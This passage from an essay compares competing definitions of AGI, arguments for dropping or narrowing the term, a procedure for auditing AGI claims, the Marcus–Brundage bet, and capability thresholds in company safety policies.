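The framework measures autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from a tool that a person controls to an agent that acts alone. A company could therefore keep a very capable system under close control without lowering its performance level. OpenAI's charter combines capability and autonomy by requiring AGI to be "highly autonomous".

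The framework's greatest strength is probably that it matches common usage, since people often describe each other as competent or expert, and as having broad or narrow abilities. The framework is less exact than its percentiles suggest, because its creators described a suitable set of tests but did not supply one. Aguilera Briones therefore gives it only a partial mark for testability.

Someone must also decide how to combine the results. Suppose a system performs at the 99th percentile on six of ten tasks and like a beginner on the other four. If a general level requires reaching that level on most tasks, and "most" means more than half, the system is a Virtuoso AGI. If "most" means at least eight out of ten, the same system is only Emerging. Adding five more tasks that the system does badly would also lower its level, even if "most" means only more than half.

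A laboratory could use the framework to set a target, such as expert performance on a published list of tasks by the end of next year. The laboratory would then know what to test but not how to build the machine, because the framework excludes internal processes by design. A system that relies on a huge phrasebook and a system that learns could reach the same level at translation, although the second would do better on tasks that test learning.

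The main value judgments are which tasks to include, which people to compare the model with, and how many weak areas to tolerate. Because the framework leaves these open, many researchers can use it, but two laboratories could also report different levels for the same model without either making a mistake.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* makes those choices explicitly. It defines AGI as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues specified what this includes using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed by analysing how people's results on many tests vary together.

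"A Definition of AGI" takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and gives each 10 per cent of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving long-term memories, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. It divides each ability into smaller parts and proposes tests for them. A machine that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100 per cent.

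GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 per cent overall, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories. Aguilera Briones calls this profile "jagged". Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are now better evidence of how the test works than of what AI can do.

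This is the most exact proposal that people can use to test a machine. It also gives clearer guidance than *Levels of AGI*, because a laboratory whose model scored zero for memory storage would know what to work on. But the laboratory would not know whether to redesign how the model learns or attach a searchable database. Ten separate fixes could raise the score to 100 without showing that the abilities work together. Wang makes this objection to defining intelligence as a collection of functions.

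Equal weights treat speed as exactly as important as reasoning, so they are not neutral. Suppose someone who wanted a reliable long-term assistant gave memory storage 30 per cent and divided the other 70 per cent equally among the remaining nine abilities. GPT-5 earned 57 of the 90 points available for those nine, so its new total would be 57 ÷ 90 × 70, or about 44 per cent. If the total were instead GPT-5's lowest score on any ability, it would be zero. All of these calculations are valid, and the best one depends on what the person wants from the machine.

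Psychologists have also tested the theory mainly on people. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for being testable and for specifying whom to compare with, but warns that a test may not measure the same thing in a machine. Wang had earlier explained why this could happen with IQ tests. People begin life with fairly similar abilities, so someone who solves more problems has probably learned better. But a developer can build or train a program specifically to solve those problems, and the program may be unable to learn anything else.

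Goldfeder and colleagues think the comparison with people is too narrow. They point out that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess by a computer's standards, and they deny that human intelligence is general. Their argument is a good reason not to treat an educated adult as the upper limit of intelligence, but a weaker objection to using one as a milestone, since people already have a good idea of what educated adults can do.

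### How differently would they rank the same machines?

We can compare the definitions using three machines. The first is a chess computer like Deep Blue. The second is a chatbot that has broad knowledge and can use corrections within a conversation, but its parameters are fixed and it saves nothing afterwards. The third is a beginner that started with almost no skills and has learned a little about many subjects. It is still bad at all of them but is improving steadily. The definitions would probably rank the machines as follows.

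| | Chess computer | Chatbot | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Last, because its ability is fixed | Second, if learning within a conversation counts | First |
| Legg and Hutter | Probably last | Unclear without a reference machine and tests | Unclear for the same reason |
| Chollet | Last, unless the scope is chess | Depends on how much relevant training it had | First if it needs little practice, otherwise lower |
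| *Levels of AGI* | Virtuoso, but narrow | Highest of the three in generality | Emerging at best |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Close to zero | First by a wide margin | Low |

The chess computer does badly at almost everything but chess, and the definitions largely agree that one excellent skill is not general intelligence. *Levels of AGI* rates it high on performance and low on generality, but has no rule for whether a narrow virtuoso ranks above or below an emerging general system.

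The chatbot and the beginner are a harder case. Wang's definition ranks the beginner higher, while Hendrycks and colleagues' ranks the chatbot higher. More testing wouldn't change this, because both definitions describe the machines correctly. Wang thinks systems can't be meaningfully ranked together if their builders had very different ideas of intelligence. That may be too strict, since a customer could reasonably compare both machines as translators, though this would compare only their skill at translation.

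Similar disagreements arise over existing AI systems. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance alone, with no fixed list of tasks. It did not hold under *Levels of AGI*, the ten-ability test or Chollet's definition, and the result under OpenAI's economic definition was unclear without evidence that machines could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might score them differently. GPT-6 Astra's later ARC-AGI results have also made the evidence for the verdict on Chollet's definition out of date.

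An ordinary adult would do reasonably well under four of the five proposals, and might under Legg and Hutter's too. Adults have a wide range of skills and can learn new ones, and Wang observes that the two roughly go together in people. This may be why people could use "intelligence" for both for so long, much as Carnap's contemporaries used "probability" for two different concepts. Developers can now build machines that have either a wide range of skills or the ability to learn new ones without much of the other, so a laboratory has to say which of these it wants.

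## Should researchers set narrower goals or drop the term AGI?

A laboratory can choose which abilities it wants a machine to have without settling what intelligence is. Some researchers would therefore replace AGI with more specific goals or a different term. Others would keep the term and set stricter rules for claiming to have achieved it.

### The case against AGI as the field's main goal

In their 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their "north-star goal". They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and think that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

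- Illusion of consensus. People use the same term and assume that they have the same aim.
- Supercharging bad science. A vague goal makes it easy to fit an impressive conclusion to any result. One group treated a model's ability to link objects with a wider scene as evidence of "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality. Researchers present a goal as purely technical when it also involves political, social or ethical choices.
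- Goal lottery. Luck or incentives lead people to adopt a goal. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while the industry bet heavily on expert systems.
- Generality debt. Developers rely on a system being general to put off deciding what it is for. The postponed work gets harder, because nobody can test a system under normal operating conditions if it is supposed to work in all conditions.
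- Normalised exclusion. The people whom a technology affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals. Few organisations can afford the computing power for AGI research, which narrows the group further.

These problems also occur in research unrelated to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept this and claim only that AGI makes the problems worse. They support the claim with examples but don't compare AGI projects with other AI projects, so it is unclear how much dropping the term would help.

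They make three recommendations. The first is specificity, which means stating scientific, engineering and societal goals in enough detail for others to judge whether they are worth pursuing. The second is pluralism, which means having many goals and several ways of reaching each, and spreading the field's computing power more evenly among them. The third is the inclusion of users, data annotators, other disciplines and the people a system will affect. For example, if a hospital wanted software to write discharge letters, engineers might aim for medical accuracy, while patients might point out that they mostly need to know when to come back.

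Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should drop AGI as a goal instead of trying to define it better, though they acknowledge that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the traps and that they can't rule out a better account. They give three reasons. First, people are often drawn to AGI because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Second, the term has such strong cultural associations that even a careful definition may feed hype. Third, unifying stories distract researchers from what people need. If the field must have one overarching goal, they argue, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

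The point about hype has held up well. By September 2026 there were plenty of careful definitions, and Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived without using any of them. The argument about a single vision is weaker, because a laboratory can adopt one definition for its own work without expecting others to follow. The proposed replacement, "benefiting human beings," has a bigger problem. It is a purpose, and people who agree on it may disagree completely about what to build, so as a research goal it would create the same illusion of consensus as AGI.

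### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system with SAI could learn to surpass humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

They think a good definition of the field's goal must be feasible, meaning that a real system could meet it; internally consistent, so that a definition of "general" intelligence describes something general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

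They reject every definition they list because each fails at least one of these tests. In their view, the definition in *Levels of AGI* fails the feasibility test because no system with finite resources could perform well at so many tasks without adapting to them. Defining AGI as matching a well-educated adult fails the consistency test because they don't consider human abilities general. OpenAI's definition fails the assessability test because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing list of jobs.

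The consistency test is mostly a complaint about the word "general". OpenAI could pass it without changing anything it builds, by keeping the definition in its charter and calling what it defines "economically useful AI". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they describe the goal of an entire field, because people who think humans are general may aim only to imitate humans.

SAI passes the consistency test because it doesn't claim to be general. Its feasibility is less certain. The "No Free Lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues use against other definitions, is about learning methods, so it applies to systems that adapt as well as to those that can already do a task. SAI avoids this problem by excluding useless tasks. The definition is also slightly too strict, because no machine can surpass a person who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly. Changing the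 wording to "match or surpass" would fix that.

SAI does worst on the third test, assessability, which it can't yet pass. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined which tasks are useful, and leave this for others to debate. But the answer can change which system scores higher. Suppose system A learns to run a payroll in 2 hours and to identify bird calls in 40, while system B needs 10 hours for payroll and 5 for bird calls. If usefulness means economic value, A probably scores higher because it learns payroll faster. If both tasks count equally, B scores much higher, with an average of 7.5 hours against A's 21. Speed also depends on what a system knew beforehand, which Chollet's definition takes into account and SAI's measure does not.

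Researchers can accept the case for specialisation without adopting the new term. Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its developers designed and trained it for that task. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the human brain is general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

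Large language models are hard to reconcile with this argument, because one model can translate, write software and prove theorems. Goldfeder and colleagues say that some of these models send each query to specialised internal parts. That is true, but if a general system counts as specialised whenever its parts are, it is hard to see what result would count against their argument.

### Judging a claim that AGI has arrived

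Aguilera Briones's *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sets out a five-step procedure for anyone, such as a government, who has to decide whether to rely on someone else's definition of AGI. It doesn't propose a new goal or a new term.

1. Write down the definition behind the claim, and identify what it counts as an achievement. This could be performing tasks, replacing workers, reaching a level on a scale, having a certain profile of abilities or learning efficiently.
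2. Score the definition as low, partial or high on five criteria, with a written reason for each score.
3. Keep the scores separate, because a total could hide a serious weakness.
4. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. This part has no score, since a definition isn't wrong just because its author profits from it.
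5. Compare the evidence with the definition. If the claim leaves its definition open, conclude that the public cannot yet judge it, which is different from calling it false.

Huang's statement fails at the first step because it included no definition of AGI, and Aguilera Briones doesn't score purely rhetorical uses of the term. A supporter could repair the claim by saying, "GPT-6 Astra is AGI because it learns unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human player." The evidence would be the ARC-AGI-3 result, in which Astra did this on 96 per cent of levels. The repaired claim might score as follows.

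| Criterion | Question | Score and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalisability | Could independent evaluators agree on the result of a test? | High: the games and the scoring rule are fixed |
| Generality | Must the system succeed in many domains, or at tasks it wasn't prepared for? | High: the games are unfamiliar, though all of them are small |
| Autonomy | Is it clear whether the system must set its own goals? | Partial: players must work out the aim of each game, but the claim doesn't mention any wider autonomy |
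| Reference standard | Is it clear whom or what to compare the system with? | High: the median human player |
| Stability | Did someone set the threshold in advance, and will results stay comparable? | Low: the supporter chose the threshold after seeing Astra's score |

The audit in the fourth step would record that the non-profit ARC Prize wrote and ran the test, and that Nvidia, whose chief executive made the original claim, sells the chips. It would also record that ARC Prize does not accept a perfect score as proof of AGI. The repaired claim is much better than the original. Its evidence is sound, and the remaining dispute is whether learning small games efficiently is enough for AGI. The procedure can't settle that, but it keeps people from arguing about Astra's score when they disagree about the definition.

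Independent evaluators have not yet tested whether they would give the same scores. Having three possible scores also leaves much to judgement, and someone else might rate these games low on generality.

### Criteria fixed in advance

People can prevent the kind of weakness that gave the repaired claim its low score by agreeing on a criterion before they see the results. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did this in December 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by that date, and agreed that doing so would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

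1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot, characters and their motives.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
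6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, also with little or no human involvement.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, again with little or no human involvement.
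10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Using ten completely separate systems for the tasks isn't allowed. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics.

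They expect ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks and experts the next two, while the last four are at the limits of human ability. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or a typical expert can do would therefore score six and lose. Eight successes would be strong evidence of general ability, but a lower score would not show that a system is less capable than an average adult.

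Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, so he has a reason to read the tasks strictly. He also wrote this before the autumn's results in mathematics, which are relevant to at least two of the tasks.

The tenth task now looks within reach. Astra had already done something similar with the Navier–Stokes proof in September. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of a conjecture from 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. But the agreed test requires success on all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics, according to a clarification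 that Marcus and Brundage published after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the original task.

The Riemann proof is weaker evidence for the ninth task. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The bet had already specified "little or no human involvement" almost two years earlier. The judges may also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

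OpenAI's October release of many mathematical results is harder to assess. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure or its failure rate. He thought the system might be a real step towards AGI, or might have "no generality whatsoever" outside fields where a computer can check the answers.

Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth task, although the test's small games are much simpler than most commercial video games. The judges have broad discretion over this and over what counts as "Pulitzer-calibre". On the prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). That forecast is undated, so it may predate these results.

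A criterion set in advance can make people admit that they were wrong. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that Litt bet against AI writing a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and conceded in 2026. But people can still be unsure whether a criterion has been met. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster first decided that a similar prediction about a top mathematics journal had failed, but then found the case "a bit more ambiguous" on a closer look.

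### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies already do without the term AGI when they decide which models need extra safeguards. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and OpenAI's preparedness framework use thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 version covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that can improve itself. If a model crosses a threshold, these policies can restrict how the company releases it.

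This is more useful for safety than asking whether a model is AGI. A model that could plan an attack on a power grid but couldn't follow a film would fail most definitions of AGI and still be dangerous. Aguilera Briones also observes that false alarms are reasonable to accept in a rule meant to trigger protection early, but not in a public verdict that AGI has arrived. A company could therefore set a low danger threshold and accept some unnecessary precautions.

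The companies still write the thresholds and decide whether their own models have crossed them. This makes a precise threshold less reassuring, because the same companies want to release the models. According to Aguilera Briones, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision with advice from an internal safety group, and the company publishes its reasons for changing the framework. Anthropic also certifies its own results, but it publishes risk reports and a log of changes, and says it wants independent external review.

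Thresholds cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. They also don't specify what researchers should build, so they can replace AGI as a trigger for safeguards but not as a research goal.

### Rewriting "we aim to build AGI"

Suppose a laboratory announces, "We aim to build AGI." Its managers ask the staff what they mean by AGI, and most say they want one system that can learn office jobs the way a new employee does. The laboratory could state that goal instead.

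A narrower goal would need a standard for good work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) offers a simple one. A staff member listed real tasks from the job, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model, and counted AI as successful only if its first attempt was good enough to use in practice. The forecast for the interface task was a 10 per cent chance of success by the end of 2026 and 50 per cent by late 2027.

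| Part | Rewritten statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give small charities administrative help that they cannot afford now | Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want specific societal goals, and would involve the charities in choosing them |
| Research goal | Build one system that learns an unfamiliar office job from the material a new employee would receive | Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise learning over existing skill; Marcus and Brundage rule out a separate system for each task |
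| Success criterion | By the end of 2028, after a week on each of 20 jobs, the system does at least 16 well enough for the charity to use its work without corrections | Epoch AI judges work by whether someone would use it; Marcus and Brundage set a date and a pass mark of 80 per cent |
| Test set-up | Charities choose the jobs after the code is final. The laboratory spends at most $500 per job, gives no extra human help, and publishes the tools it used and every failure | Marcus and Brundage limit cost and effort; Marcus criticises results with no published procedure or failure rate |
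| Rule for announcing changes | The laboratory publishes each change with its date, its reason and the old wording. A change applies only to later tests, and an outside panel must approve it | Aguilera Briones favours recorded changes that don't alter earlier results, and asks who approves them |

The jobs, prices and numbers are invented, and another laboratory could choose very different ones. The statement also doesn't define intelligence. If a critic said that a system that passed was not intelligent, the laboratory could agree without withdrawing anything.

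If the system managed only 15 jobs, the laboratory would have to report that it had missed its goal. It could then lower the pass mark to 14, but it would have to publish both versions and test the system on new jobs, rather than count the first test as a success.

### The costs of narrower goals

People can game a specific goal, often more easily than a vague one, because they know exactly what to aim for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes growing concern about the gaming of benchmarks. It cites research suggesting that a model's rank on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. It also cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, from 2 per cent in one mathematics benchmark to 42 per cent in GSM8K. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are themselves wary of the ARC-AGI tests for encouraging people to chase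 scores, although the tests are quite specific about what they measure.

The office-work laboratory could cheat without changing the jobs, by secretly running the test several times and publishing only the best result. Suppose its system can do 70 per cent of such jobs, which is below the 80 per cent pass mark. If success on each job is independent, the system has about a 24 per cent chance of passing a test by getting 16 or more out of 20. With five tests, the laboratory would have a pass to publish about 74 per cent of the time. The rule about publishing every failure prevents this if the laboratory obeys it. A test with 100 jobs and the same pass mark would also help, because the system would pass a single test only about 2 per cent of the time, but each test would cost five times as much.

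Narrower goals could also lose the integration that AGI researchers wanted. If each laboratory chooses a specific task, the result may be many excellent programs that nobody can combine, much like the situation that led people to adopt the term AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues would mind this less, since they expect the best results from specialized systems that engineers connect where necessary. Researchers who disagree can make integration the specific goal. The office-work statement does this by requiring one system to learn every job, so a goal can be exact and still cover a wide range of abilities.

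A laboratory that sets a narrower goal could also lose support. "We aim to build AGI" is more exciting than a promise to do sixteen office jobs for charities, and it lets investors, engineers and journalists each imagine the machine they want. There is little direct evidence of how much money or talent a laboratory would lose by being more specific. Some companies use the AGI label with little visible AGI work, which suggests that at least some people think the name is useful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a single shared goal can be valuable when people need to act together, as with climate change, but they don't think AI research should assume that it needs one. A laboratory that depends on excitement may disagree, but a funder who wants to know what the money will produce has good reason to prefer the more specific promise.
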